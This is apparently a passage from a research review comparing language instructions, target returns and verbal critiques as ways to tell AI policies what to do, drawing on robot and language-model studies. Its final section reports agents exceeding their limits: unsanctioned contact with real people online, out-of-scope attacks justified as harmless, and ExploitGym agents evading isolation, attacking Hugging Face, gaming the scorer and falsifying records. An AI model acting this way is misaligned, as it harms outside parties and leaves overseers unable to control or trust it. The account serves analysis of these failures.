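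A remark is especially harmful if it resembles a command or mentions objects in the scene. The researchers told a robot in a simulated home to find a lid and move it to a black table, and added that there was an apple on the sofa. The robot went to the sofa to look for the lid. When it didn't find one, it began picking up unrelated objects around the home.

Moskalenko and colleagues also measured how similar the remarks were to the commands in the internal representation of Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA. The more similar they were, the less often the robot succeeded. Using a separate language model to remove irrelevant text before it reached the robot helped with random remarks, but this filter still had trouble with remarks that resembled commands.

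These results are compatible with ICBench, where changing a word made little difference, because a single wrong colour leaves most of the sentence intact, while a long remark changes much of the text that the network receives. A robot's behaviour can therefore change more in response to an irrelevant remark than to a detail that matters.

### The right answer and the wrong block

In LIBERO, a policy can often succeed by using only the scene and ignoring the instruction. *RoboSemanticBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this shortcut. The robot receives a multiple-choice question, such as an arithmetic problem, and a list that assigns each answer to a lettered block. It has to pick up the block assigned to the correct answer. Both the layout and the assignment change in every episode, so a policy that ignores the question can only guess.

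The researchers fine-tuned nine models and recorded how often each grasped any block, $G$, and how often it chose the correct one, $T$. With $N$ blocks on the table, their score for understanding is

$$\frac{T/G - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

which is 0 for random choices and 1 for perfect ones. On arithmetic questions with four blocks, π0.5 grasped a block in 98.0% of episodes and the correct one in 32.8%. The score is $(0.335 - 0.25)/0.75 \approx 0.11$. This was its best result in any of the six suites, and its average was 0.05. Six of the nine models had negative averages, so they chose worse than chance.

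The lowest scores are too low to be explained by models ignoring the question. In a suite with ten blocks, one model, QwenGR00T, grasped a block in 97% of episodes but chose the correct one in only 0.6%, while random choices would have been right about 10% of the time. Some systematic bias in the training or the test must have caused this, but Yu and colleagues don't identify it.

The questions test knowledge as well as obedience, so a robot could fail because it can't do the sums. To check this, the researchers trained a version of the model to write out its reasoning before acting. They looked at arithmetic episodes in which the robot grasped a block but failed the task. In 90% of these, the written reasoning named the correct block but the arm took a different one, so the part of the network that moves the arm didn't use the answer from the part that produces text.

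### Attempts to restore the influence of language

Hou and Zhao added demonstrations of new tasks to the training data, the most direct remedy. Other researchers changed what happens at run time.

Fang and colleagues use a method called counterfactual action guidance. The software predicts one action from the images and the instruction, $a_{\text{full}}$, and another from the images alone, $a_{\text{vision}}$. It then exaggerates the difference:

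$$a = a_{\text{vision}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{vision}})$$

Suppose the robot would move its gripper 5 cm to the left, towards a familiar object, if it had no instruction, but only 3 cm to the left with one. The instruction shifts the movement 2 cm to the right, and $\omega$ multiplies that shift. With $\omega = 1$, the robot moves 3 cm to the left, as it normally would with the instruction. With $\omega = 3$, it moves 1 cm to the right. If $\omega$ is too large, the robot becomes clumsy.

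Zhang and colleagues change the attention weights. They find tokens with unusually strong activations, which tend to absorb attention regardless of their meaning, and shift some of that attention to other words in the instruction. Dong and colleagues store the network's internal states from runs with English instructions. When a step seems to depend on language, their method pulls the current state towards similar stored ones.

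| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of new tasks | π0.5, success on all 59 LangGap tasks | 21.4% | 22.8% |
| Counterfactual action guidance | π0.5, success on LIBERO-CF | 13.2% | 21.7% |
| Shifted attention (lower is better) | π0, original task completed on ICBench | 90.2% | 70.4% |
| | OpenVLA-OFT, same measure | 96.7% | 79.5% |
| | π0.5, same measure | 94.3% | 92.2% |
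| Stored English states | π0.5, average success in nine other languages | 57.5% | 81.1% |
| Written reasoning before acting | QwenGR00T, correct block | 10.7% | 16.0% |
| Image questions mixed into robot training | QwenGR00T, correct block | 10.7% | 8.2% |

Extra demonstrations raised success on a single new task from about 4% to 90%, which Hou and Zhao attribute to memorisation. With five new tasks, success rose from 0% to 28%, but it was only 4% when the training data also included all 40 original tasks. They trained on one consumer graphics card with small batches, so a larger training run might do better.

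Action guidance reduced wrong behaviour more than it increased right behaviour. With guidance, OpenVLA-OFT's completion of the original task fell from 78.6% to 41.0% of attempts, but its success at the requested task rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. Fang and colleagues point out that guidance can't supply a skill that the policy lacks. They also tried leaving out the instruction at random during training, a standard technique for image generators, but this lowered π0.5's success on the Spatial tasks of LIBERO-CF from 24.4% to 3.7%.

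It is less clear why shifting attention improved results. Zhang and colleagues argue that images draw attention away from the instruction, but their published formula moves attention between text tokens and leaves the total attention on images unchanged. π0, which improved most, used a different version of the method.

The stored English states gave the largest gain, but they come from training runs, so they may mainly lead the policy back to tasks it already knows. Their effect on a new task in another language is untested. For π0.5, correcting every step worked almost as well as correcting only the chosen steps.

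None of the models with written reasoning or extra image questions reached 17.5%, the average score expected from random choices across the suites with four and ten blocks.

### From simulated tables to real ones

Nearly all of these figures come from simulation. Fang and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a physical robot arm, with 10 attempts per instruction. For each scene, they fine-tuned it on 20 demonstrations of one task and at most one of each alternative. As in simulation, it often reached for the wrong object, and action guidance raised average success by 17 percentage points. But it failed less completely than in simulation. When the user asked for a cube or a toy basketball, neither of which had appeared in fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded in 5 and 6 of 10 attempts, respectively.

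A few demonstrations also helped a lot on the physical arm. π0.5 never put a cup in a basket without a demonstration of that task. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts after one demonstration and 8 of 10 after two, though these samples are small. Zhang and colleagues also tried their method on a physical arm, but they tested a single task and reported no counts.

The simulated results may partly reflect the models' fine-tuning on LIBERO. Because most scenes in LIBERO have only one task, fine-tuning on it could teach a model to disregard language it previously understood. The results therefore don't show how a policy would behave after training on many tasks in each scene.

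The commands in these tests are also simple, usually to pick something up and put it somewhere. Hou and Zhao note that they didn't test negation or the order of actions. None of these benchmarks measures whether a robot would obey a condition such as "without crossing the wet floor".

### What models do with an unstated requirement

An empty instruction permits every behaviour. When Fang and colleagues ran π0.5 in 50 trials without an instruction, it usually repeated the most familiar behaviour from its training data, reaching for the object it had learned to grasp in that scene.

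Language models draw on far broader data, so their guesses can be better. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) describes a controlled test with 60 plausible requirements for three tasks. The researchers wrote an automatic check for each requirement and had people validate it. They then gave models prompts that stated some requirements and omitted others, and measured how often the output met each one.

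The models often met requirements that the prompt did not state, but they did so inconsistently, and their behaviour was more likely to get worse after a model update on these requirements than on stated ones. A user who leaves out a requirement because the model already meets it may therefore get a different result from the next version with the same prompt.

Stating every requirement isn't reliable either. When the researchers put all the requirements into one prompt, performance fell because the models had trouble following long and complex instructions. Users have to choose which requirements to state and leave the rest to the model.

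An agent can also make better guesses by inferring rewards from the user's words. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* tests this on flight booking. Suppose JetBlue offers a flight for \$300, another airline offers one for \$200, and the user says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". An agent that only follows instructions books that flight. An agent that infers rewards also learns that the user may be willing to pay \$100 more for JetBlue, which helps it choose among different flights next time. If JetBlue had been cheaper, the same request would have been weaker evidence that the user prefers the airline.

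The comparison method in that test translated the words into an action, then inferred rewards from that action. The model that reasoned about the speaker's choice of words inferred the rewards more accurately and better predicted the best action in new situations.

### When the agent can ask

An agent can ask the user instead of guessing. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests this with agents that operate a computer for simulated users. The users left out requirements mostly in tasks that involved finding information. On these tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model tested did so in more than 5%.

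Only 24% of the 609 questions the models asked concerned a requirement that the user had omitted. Another 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement.

An agent can ask too often. If half of all instructions are vague, an agent that always asks will catch every vague one but make the right decision only half the time. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask useful questions, therefore reports both measures. The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84.0% of all cases, vague and clear. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably in how well they judged when to ask.

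The quality of the questions matters too. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks and used a language model to classify what was wrong with the agents' questions. Among trials with questions, GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38%, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Across all models, agents asked for too little clarification in 26% of trials, and in 48% of those where the task failed. This is only a correlation, and hard tasks may cause both the lack of clarification and the failure. Still, the agents performed worse than they did with the complete instruction, even though the simulated user was supposed to supply whatever the original prompt contained.

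Measuring how much a question helps is difficult because agents tend to ask when a task is already hard. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked a question in 7.5% of cases on information tasks where the original request also failed, compared with 2.9% on the others. Simply comparing cases with and without a question would therefore make questions look harmful. Within the same task, cases with a question did better than those without for four models and worse for five.

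*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates the benefit differently. Each run with an incomplete instruction has an outcome $Y$, and $C$ is 1 if the agent asked for clarification and 0 if it didn't. The estimated outcome is

$$Y^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)\,Y + C\,F$$

where $F$ is the average result of three runs of the same task with the complete instruction. If an agent asked a question and then failed, but succeeded in two of the three complete runs, its outcome rises from 0 to 0.67.

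This calculation assumes that asking the user works as well as having the complete instruction from the start. The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* were less helpful than that. In 78% of their answers, they added details that were not in the task, and in 9% they contradicted it. Cases with a contradictory answer scored an average of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the rest. Some of this may come from the language model that plays the user, so the effect could differ with real people.

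Real people can't answer every question either. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines which questions about software tasks affect success and which ones users can answer. The researchers trained a model, CLARITI, to favour questions that meet both conditions. In a test where the agent could ask a simulated user only one round of questions, before writing code, it succeeded 36.8% of the time with CLARITI's questions. GPT-5's questions led to a similar success rate, but it asked 5.1 on average, compared with CLARITI's 3.0. Beyond a certain number, more questions often didn't help or made the results worse.

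## Experiments that swap or combine the two inputs

The target-return sweeps and the instruction swaps used different networks, robots and data, so their results can't show which input works better under equal conditions. A fairer test is to train one architecture several times on the same trajectories, changing only the conditioning input.

### One architecture, three inputs

*Is Feedback All You Need?* (McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2023) compared several versions of a Decision Transformer on eight levels of the BabyAI grid world. One version received the return-to-go, another the instruction, and a third language feedback on the agent's actions.

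A program writes the feedback from templates. When the agent completes part of its task, it receives "task feedback", which is praise that names the object involved. When it tries something impossible, such as walking into a wall or picking up a door, it receives "rule feedback", which is an explanation of why the action failed. At all other steps, it receives a fixed message that no feedback is available.

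A policy that acted at random generated the training data, with 1,280 episodes for each of the four single-room levels and 12,800 for each of the four mazes. The researchers kept failures as well as successes. An agent gets a reward, of at most 1, only when it completes the whole task. The researchers compared the versions by the average share of sub-goals the agent completed. "Put a yellow ball next to the green box" has four sub-goals: reaching the ball, picking it up, reaching the box and putting the ball beside it.

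For each level, they tested each version on 128 new layouts that resembled the training layouts. They also used layouts with something new, such as a yellow box as the goal after training on other yellow objects and boxes of other colors.

On the familiar kind of layout, the version with feedback alone scored 4.96 percentage points higher than the one with the instruction alone and 0.05 points higher than the one with the return alone, so the return scored about 4.9 points higher than the instruction. On the layouts with something new, feedback's lead was 4.96 points over the instruction and 2.33 over the return, so the return scored about 2.6 points higher than the instruction.

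With 128 independent test episodes per level, the standard error of a difference averaged over eight levels is at most about 2.2 points. Feedback and return therefore perform about equally well on familiar layouts, while the instruction's deficit probably reflects more than chance variation between test episodes. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty.

### Why the instruction taught so little

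The likely reason is the random data, although McCallum and colleagues don't discuss this. A random policy's action probabilities don't depend on the instruction $l$, so $\beta(a \mid s, l) = \beta(a \mid s)$, and a network that imitates the policy has nothing to learn from $l$. The return-to-go is more useful because the software computes it after the episode, and successful random episodes contain more useful moves than unsuccessful ones.

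A high return still doesn't indicate which object the user wants. Suppose the delivery robot stands between a red parcel on its left and a blue one on its right, and moves at random. The instruction is to bring the red parcel in half of the recorded episodes and the blue one in the other half, and only delivering the named parcel earns 4 points. The robot turns left, turns right, or drives into a shelf and gets stuck, each a third of the time. It delivers the named parcel 20% of the time when it first turns towards that parcel, 5% of the time when it first turns the other way, and never after hitting the shelf.

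A user now asks for the red parcel. If the robot's later moves stay random, the reweighting formula gives:

| Conditioning input | Turns left | Turns right | Hits the shelf | Delivers the red parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 33% | 33% | 33% | 8.3% |
| Target return of 4 only | 50% | 50% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Both | 80% | 20% | 0% | 17.0% |

The robot learns from the return to avoid the shelf, which helps with every instruction. The instruction makes a difference only when the network also gets data on which episodes succeeded. McCallum and colleagues' architecture can take both inputs, but their published results don't include that combination.

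Their test also gives little evidence about how well each input conveys a goal. The agent given only the return had no information about which object to look for. Neither did the agent given only feedback, because the researchers replaced its messages with a meaningless placeholder at test time. Both matched or beat an agent that was given the instruction, so their advantage must have come from moving around more effectively. When the feedback agent received real messages at test time, its score fell by 2.34 points on familiar layouts and by 4.99 on the others. McCallum and colleagues suspect that the messages an agent gets at test time differ from those in the random training episodes.

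The success of feedback also needs an explanation, because a random policy's next action doesn't depend on earlier messages either. Perhaps the network sees a message together with the action it describes. The message would then work as a hindsight label, as the return-to-go does.

### Adding feedback to the other inputs

McCallum and colleagues also combined feedback with each of the other two inputs. Their tables compare each combination with its own baseline. Adding the differences puts all nine versions on one scale, in percentage points above the version with the instruction alone:

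| Input during training | Familiar layouts | Layouts with something new |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0 | 0 |
| Instruction and task feedback | −1.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction and rule feedback | +5.6 | +2.1 |
| Instruction and both kinds of feedback | +4.3 | +2.4 |
| Both kinds of feedback | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| Return | +4.9 | +2.6 |
| Return and rule feedback | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Return and both kinds of feedback | +7.6 | +5.2 |
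| Return and task feedback | +8.7 | +5.9 |

Adding the instruction to both kinds of feedback slightly lowers the score, while adding the return raises it by 2.6 points on familiar layouts. This fits the idea that the instruction was of little use in these data.

Task feedback did best when combined with the target return and worst when combined with the instruction. McCallum and colleagues suggest that the instruction and task feedback are hard for the model to use together because both concern long stretches of behaviour. This combination was the only one that improved overall, by about 4 points, when the agent received real feedback at test time.

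The networks had only three layers and one attention head, and all the text came from templates. The choice of data probably matters more than either. If the episodes had come from demonstrators who followed their instructions, the instruction would have helped predict their actions, and the ranking could have been different.

### Describing the task and the return in one text

Zhang, Martinez and colleagues (2026) used data of that kind in *Decision Transformers As Zero-Shot Learners via Text-Behavior Alignment*. They trained a separate agent on each of many related tasks and recorded its behaviour, so the actions in the data depend on the task. Their model, the Text-Guided Decision Transformer (TG-DT), has to carry out a new task from a description alone.

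Each recorded trajectory gets a templated description that includes the task, the environment, the length and return of a typical good attempt, and the return of the recorded attempt. The policy is therefore conditioned on text that contains a target return. For a new task, Zhang and colleagues estimate the numbers from the training tasks. In one test description, the task is for a simulated HalfCheetah to maintain about 2.3 metres per second, and the expected return and the return of "this demonstration" are both listed as −20.

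With ordinary target returns, researchers needed trial runs to find the return that corresponded to each speed. In TG-DT, the user can state the speed directly and use the return to specify the quality of the attempt.

The model learns to imitate the recorded actions, and two further objectives encourage it to connect text with behaviour. The first one turns trajectory $j$ and its description into vectors $e^\tau_j$ and $e^p_j$, and adds this term to the loss:

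$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(e^\tau_j, e^p_j)/\kappa)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(e^\tau_j, e^p_k)/\kappa)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, $B$ is the number of pairs in the training batch, and $\kappa$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar pairs from dissimilar ones. The term is small when a trajectory resembles its own description more than the others in the batch. A second term compares each description with the trajectories in the same way. Most of the other descriptions belong to different tasks, so this objective mainly trains the model to tell tasks apart.

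The second objective trains the model to judge whether a description and a trajectory belong together. Some of the false pairs combine a trajectory with the description of a better or worse attempt at the same task, so the model has to consider the quality of the attempt to detect them.

Both objectives improved performance. In Ant-dir, where a four-legged robot has to walk in a given direction, the full model scored an average of 383.4 with expert data. It scored 322.1 without the first objective, 298.7 without the second, and 133.6 without either. Giving the text directly to a network trained by imitation was far less effective, as in the robot experiments where policies ignored their instructions.

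Two of the methods in the comparison help to separate text from numbers. The Generalized Decision Transformer (GDT) conditions on the distribution of rewards in a trajectory. BAKU imitates demonstrations from a language input and doesn't use returns. None of the three interacts with the new task before the test. With training data of medium quality, they earned these average returns:

| Task | Rewards only (GDT) | Text only (BAKU) | Text with a return (TG-DT) |
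|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, running forwards or backwards | 129.2 | 348.6 | 549.9 |
| HalfCheetah, running at a given speed | −218.4 | −110.5 | −93.0 |
| Ant, walking in a given direction | 167.9 | 277.2 | 328.3 |
| Robot arm, 3 new tasks after 10 in training | 169.8 | 216.3 | 361.1 |
| Robot arm, 5 new tasks after 45 in training | 153.2 | 163.2 | 309.6 |

Both directions were in the training data, so the first row doesn't test new tasks. It is the clearest example of what rewards leave out, because running fast forwards and running fast backwards can earn the same rewards on their respective tasks. A few demonstrations of the task raised GDT's score from 129.2 to 569.7, so it could run but apparently didn't know which way. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because GDT scored 779.3 without demonstrations when its training data came from experts. The rewards it received during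 an episode may have helped it work out the direction.

The table doesn't show that adding a return to the text helps. The three networks differ in design, and TG-DT starts from BLIP, a model pretrained on images and text. By default, TG-DT also fine-tunes on a training trajectory whose description resembles that of the new task. If the return caused its lead over BAKU, the lead should be larger when the data mix good and mediocre attempts, because the return then distinguishes them. Instead, the lead was smaller with mixed data on all three tasks that had such data. On the HalfCheetah task of running forwards or backwards, it was 197 points with expert data and 137 with mixed data. A direct test would remove the return from the text or vary it, but the published ablations do neither.

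TG-DT did about as well as methods that need trial runs or demonstrations of the new task. But all the descriptions follow one template, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model is less robust to freely worded instructions.

### Numbers and words for the same set of gaits

An experiment that compares only the formats should use numbers and words that describe the same behaviour. *Generating Behaviorally Diverse Policies with Latent Diffusion Models* (Hegde, Zentner and colleagues, 2023) comes close to this.

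The method starts from archives of trained policies for four simulated robots. Each policy is a small network that makes the robot move in a particular way, and the archive sorts the policies by a few numbers, called measures, that describe this movement. One model compresses each policy's weights into a short code. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, then learns to produce such codes by gradually removing noise from a random input. The user can steer it with either measures or text, and a decoder turns the resulting code into a working policy. The measures or text therefore determine the complete policy before the robot moves.

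In one test, the researchers divided an episode of 1,000 steps into four equal parts and asked for a different random behaviour in each. They counted a run as a success if the robot stayed up for at least 800 steps, long enough to complete three behaviours and start the fourth:

| Request | Success |
|---|---|
| Random measures | 80% |
| Random text labels, from a set of 128 | 38% |
| Only labels without the word "fall" | 59% |
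| Only labels with the word "quickly" | 79% |

The gap between the first two rows is a poor measure of how well the model follows words, because some of the labels describe policies that fall over. When the user asks for one of these and the robot falls, it has followed the label, but the test counts a failure. The figure for measures also comes from only ten runs, each averaged over 50 parallel simulations, compared with 100 sequences of random labels.

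The last row shows that a word can act as a quality score. "Quickly" describes speed, but the policies with this label are also better at staying upright, so adding the word to an instruction also selects for skill. This works only because speed and stability happened to be correlated in this archive.

Measures gave more precise control than text. In Hegde and colleagues' plots, the robot's movements varied more when it was given text than when it was given measures. They think this is because language sometimes underspecifies the behaviour. One label can fit many policies in the archive, while a set of measures identifies a small region of it. But someone has to define the measures in advance, as with other numeric commands.

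### Feedback in words for a language model

Text can also replace a score as a description of quality. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on its own answers to maths and science questions, with a critique of each answer as an extra input. They argue that a single score loses too much information. For example, a reviewer might give 0.8 both to a correct but repetitive answer and to a concise one full of typos.

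During training, the critique comes before the question, and the model learns to produce the answer that received it. At run time, the user supplies the critique that the answer should earn, such as one that calls the reasoning correct and clear. Luo and colleagues call the result a feedback-conditional policy. With unlimited data, it gives answer $o$ to question $x$ with probability

$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\, p_{\text{env}}(c \mid x, o)$$

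where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p_{\text{env}}$ is the probability that the reviewer writes critique $c$ about that answer. This is the same reweighting as for target returns, with a critique in place of the return.

Conditioning on words doesn't remove the scalar reward from the mathematics. Luo and colleagues prove that this policy also maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log p_{\text{env}}(c \mid x, o)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

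The first part rewards answers likely to earn critique $c$, and the second penalizes moving away from the original model. Each critique defines its own reward function, so the user chooses a reward function by choosing the words of the critique. Nobody needs to calculate the rewards, because training by imitation on pairs of answers and critiques leads to the same policy.

As with returns, a single round of this training may not be enough. Suppose the original model gives a good answer 10% of the time, and the reviewer praises 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. Half of the praised answers are then bad, since $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$, so a policy conditioned on praise gives a good answer only half the time.

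Luo and colleagues therefore add an online stage. The model answers new questions while conditioned on praise, the reviewer criticises the answers, and the model trains on those critiques. Each round starts from the previous round's improved policy. In the example, the share of good answers would rise from 50% to 90% in the next round and to almost 99% in the one after.

Luo and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-5-nano wrote the critiques and gave scores. The researchers used those scores to train a baseline with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, so that both approaches had the same reviewer. Another baseline imitated only correct answers.

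| Training | Average accuracy, five maths tests | Average accuracy, three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Copying correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Critiques, first stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Copying correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Critiques, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The critiques did about as well as the best scalar method on both sets of tests. A lead of 0.3 points is too small to matter, since changing only the batch size for questions moved the maths result from 35.3% to 38.7%. The results therefore support the claim that this level of performance doesn't require scalar scores, but they don't show that words are better.

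Lower-quality feedback also worked. With critiques in the style of an ordinary user ("That looks right to me"), the model scored 32.8% on the maths tests, compared with 35.3% with critiques in the style of a professional reviewer under the same settings. It scored only 9.1% when taught to write critiques instead of answers.

### How precisely the critique controls the answer

After the first stage, Luo and colleagues gave the model different critiques as conditions and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. This is close to a target-return sweep, with critiques in place of numbers:

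| Requested critique | Accuracy | Answers with code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Correct but wordy | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct and clear, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |
| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |

The original model scored 63.8%. The new model responded strongly to the condition, and it still did well when the user asked for a good answer, despite having been trained on bad ones. A version of Qwen with standard instruction training scored between 76% and 78% whichever critique it received, and never used code. It was more accurate than the new model under every condition, so at this stage the critiques gave users control over the model's answers but didn't produce the best accuracy.

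The control isn't very precise. When given the third critique, which specifies a correct answer with unnecessary code, the model added the code, but its accuracy was 14.6 points lower than with the first critique. If the model had treated correctness and code as separate requests, accuracy should have stayed about the same. Perhaps answers with code were more often wrong in the training data, and the model learned that association. A user who requests a style can then also change the quality, much as "quickly" selected more stable robots.

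Conditions about length caused a more serious problem in the online stage. When the conditions included praise for conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, the reviewer called them concise, and training on those critiques made later answers even shorter. Training became unstable, and Luo and colleagues had to remove the conditions related to length. Answers then grew steadily longer.

They also argue that their method avoids reward hacking, where a model learns to please the scorer without improving. GRPO eventually earned higher scores from GPT-5-nano at about the same accuracy, which suggests that some of its gains in score did not reflect real improvement. However, repeated rounds of conditioning on praise also favour whatever answer is most likely to earn praise, so the model still has an incentive to exploit any weakness it can find in the reviewer, even when the critiques are in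 words.

The experiment still used some scores and correctness checks. The researchers discarded questions that the original model always got right or always got wrong, then selected one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining question. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to select the positive critiques for the online stage. No human wrote any of the feedback, so the results don't show how well the method would work with real users, who may be vague, inconsistent or wrong.

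Tayal, Sharma and colleagues survey training methods in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and rank them by how much of the feedback they preserve. Feedback-conditional policies keep the whole critique. Other methods use it only to decide which answers to copy, or reduce it to a score for each step or a preference between two answers. They warn that a model trained to respond to critiques may also follow incorrect ones.

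Another way to keep more information, besides keeping more of the words, is to score each reasoning step. Tayal and colleagues report that this works substantially better than giving the whole answer one score, because step scores show where an error occurred. They also point out that no formal theory yet explains when verbal feedback leads to better policies or requires less data. Luo and colleagues found that critiques took more resources to produce than scores and led to about the same accuracy, so that question remains open.

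### Giving one policy both inputs

Combined designs usually state the task in words and describe quality separately. The robot model π0.7, for example, takes an instruction and a quality score. TG-DT puts the task and the return into one text. In a feedback-conditional policy, the question sets the task and the critique describes how good the answer should be.

With an instruction $l$ and a return or score $g$, the reweighting formula becomes

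$$\pi(a \mid s, l, g) = \beta(a \mid s, l)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a, l)}{P_\beta(g \mid s, l)}$$

The first factor describes how the demonstrators responded to the instruction. The fraction now compares outcomes on that task only. If the demonstrators were equally skilled, the score may add no information.

This division addresses a weakness of each input. The instruction can specify the red parcel, which a target return of 4 cannot. The score lets the model learn from clumsy demonstrations without copying them when the user wants good performance. The designers can keep the bad episodes in the data, as Luo and colleagues did with wrong answers, and label them as bad.

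The score needs to mean the same thing across tasks. In the storeroom, a return of 4 is a perfect result for "bring the red parcel to the door" but a poor one for "bring all the parcels to the door". TG-DT's descriptions deal with this by stating the return of a good attempt as well as that of the recorded one. The scale from 1 to 5 in π0.7 avoids the problem if annotators judge each episode against its own task, but that adds annotation work.

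A score assigned after the episode can also reward luck, even if the instruction came before it. If annotators give a 5 only to fast deliveries over the wet floor, a user who asks for top quality gets that risky route, just like the user who asked for a delivery "in under ten steps".

Combining the inputs also requires broader training data, because the model needs examples of instructions and scores together. The storeroom's 16 possible requests and five quality levels make 80 combinations. If every recorded trip over the wet floor scored 1 or 2, a user who asks for that route at quality 5 is requesting a combination that isn't in the data. Neither input specifies which one takes priority, so the policy might take the dry route, which satisfies the score but ignores the instruction, or cross the wet floor badly.

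## Deployed agents that take their goals as text

Language-model agents now work from written goals for hours or days at a time, mostly writing software or testing computer security. In 2026, developers and outside evaluators described many runs in which an agent did something its user had not wanted. Most of these runs were tests or internal use at AI companies, but the agents had real tools and sometimes reached people outside the test or company. All of the agents took their goals as text, so this evidence covers natural-language instructions but not target returns.

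Some of these failures happened because the text left something out, and a better-written goal could prevent those. It would not prevent the ones where the text was clear and the agent acted against it. For the rest, the published evidence isn't enough to identify the cause.

### Gaps in the text

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that resemble real ones. In late July 2026, it also gave the models live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the models could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not specify what they were allowed to do on the internet.

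AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to a technical paper quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve the challenge through software that other people maintain. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to get a project's maintainer to cooperate. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

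AISI considers the missing rule a possible contributing cause. The prompt listed some systems as permitted and others as forbidden, but most of the internet was on neither list. A human tester would probably have inferred that strangers on GitHub were not part of the exercise, but the prompt left the model to infer this. AISI is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. If it didn't, the prompt had also left out the fact that they were real.

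A catch-all rule can close this kind of gap, but a model may not always follow it. In simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra before its public release, AISI told the model in some runs that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes still attacked other simulated targets. The model and the setting differed from those in July, so this result doesn't indicate how much the rule would have helped then.

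### Clear instructions that agents broke

In its written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra sometimes identified an action as out of scope, then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The claim that an action was not explicitly forbidden is wrong wherever the prompt contained the catch-all rule. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off during these tests, and AISI notes that the model may have acted differently because it recognised the simulation. AISI still counts the actions as failures to follow instructions.

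METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a much larger case. Three researchers from the independent organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. In July, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a test program through one specified vulnerability. The instructions ruled out every other approach and warned that using one would count as a failure. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the program can't be broken into through the specified vulnerability.

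Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them understood the limits. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it". METR searched a sample of transcripts for agents that had concluded the attack was an intended part of their task, and found none. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse the transcripts, and could check only some of its work.

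The agents seem to have treated the rule as a description of how they would be scored, not as a limit on what they could do. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any solution that didn't use the specified vulnerability, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. They therefore looked for ways to make illegitimate solutions appear legitimate. About 7% of the transcripts contain small falsifications of the record, apparently to test such methods.

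More precise instructions would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. An agent can meet a target return of 8 by delivering any two parcels, but these instructions ruled out the attack. The agents paraphrased the rule correctly, so they had understood it, but an agent's actions depend on its network's weights as well as its input.

Developers also train most such agents by reinforcement learning on scalar rewards, which can leave tendencies in the weights that compete with the written goal. Suppose training maximises the average reward $R$ minus $\lambda$ times the KL penalty for moving away from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy then responds to instruction $l$ with trajectory $\tau$ with probability

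$$\pi(\tau \mid l) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid l)\, e^{R(\tau)/\lambda}$$

Now suppose some training tasks are impossible within the rules, and the scorer gives 1 point for a pass whether or not the agent broke them. On these tasks, the original model broke the rules in 1% of runs and passed every time it did. With $\lambda = 0.2$, training multiplies the weight of those runs by $e^5 \approx 148$, so their share rises from 1% to 60%. The instruction hasn't changed, and the model may understand it just as well as before.

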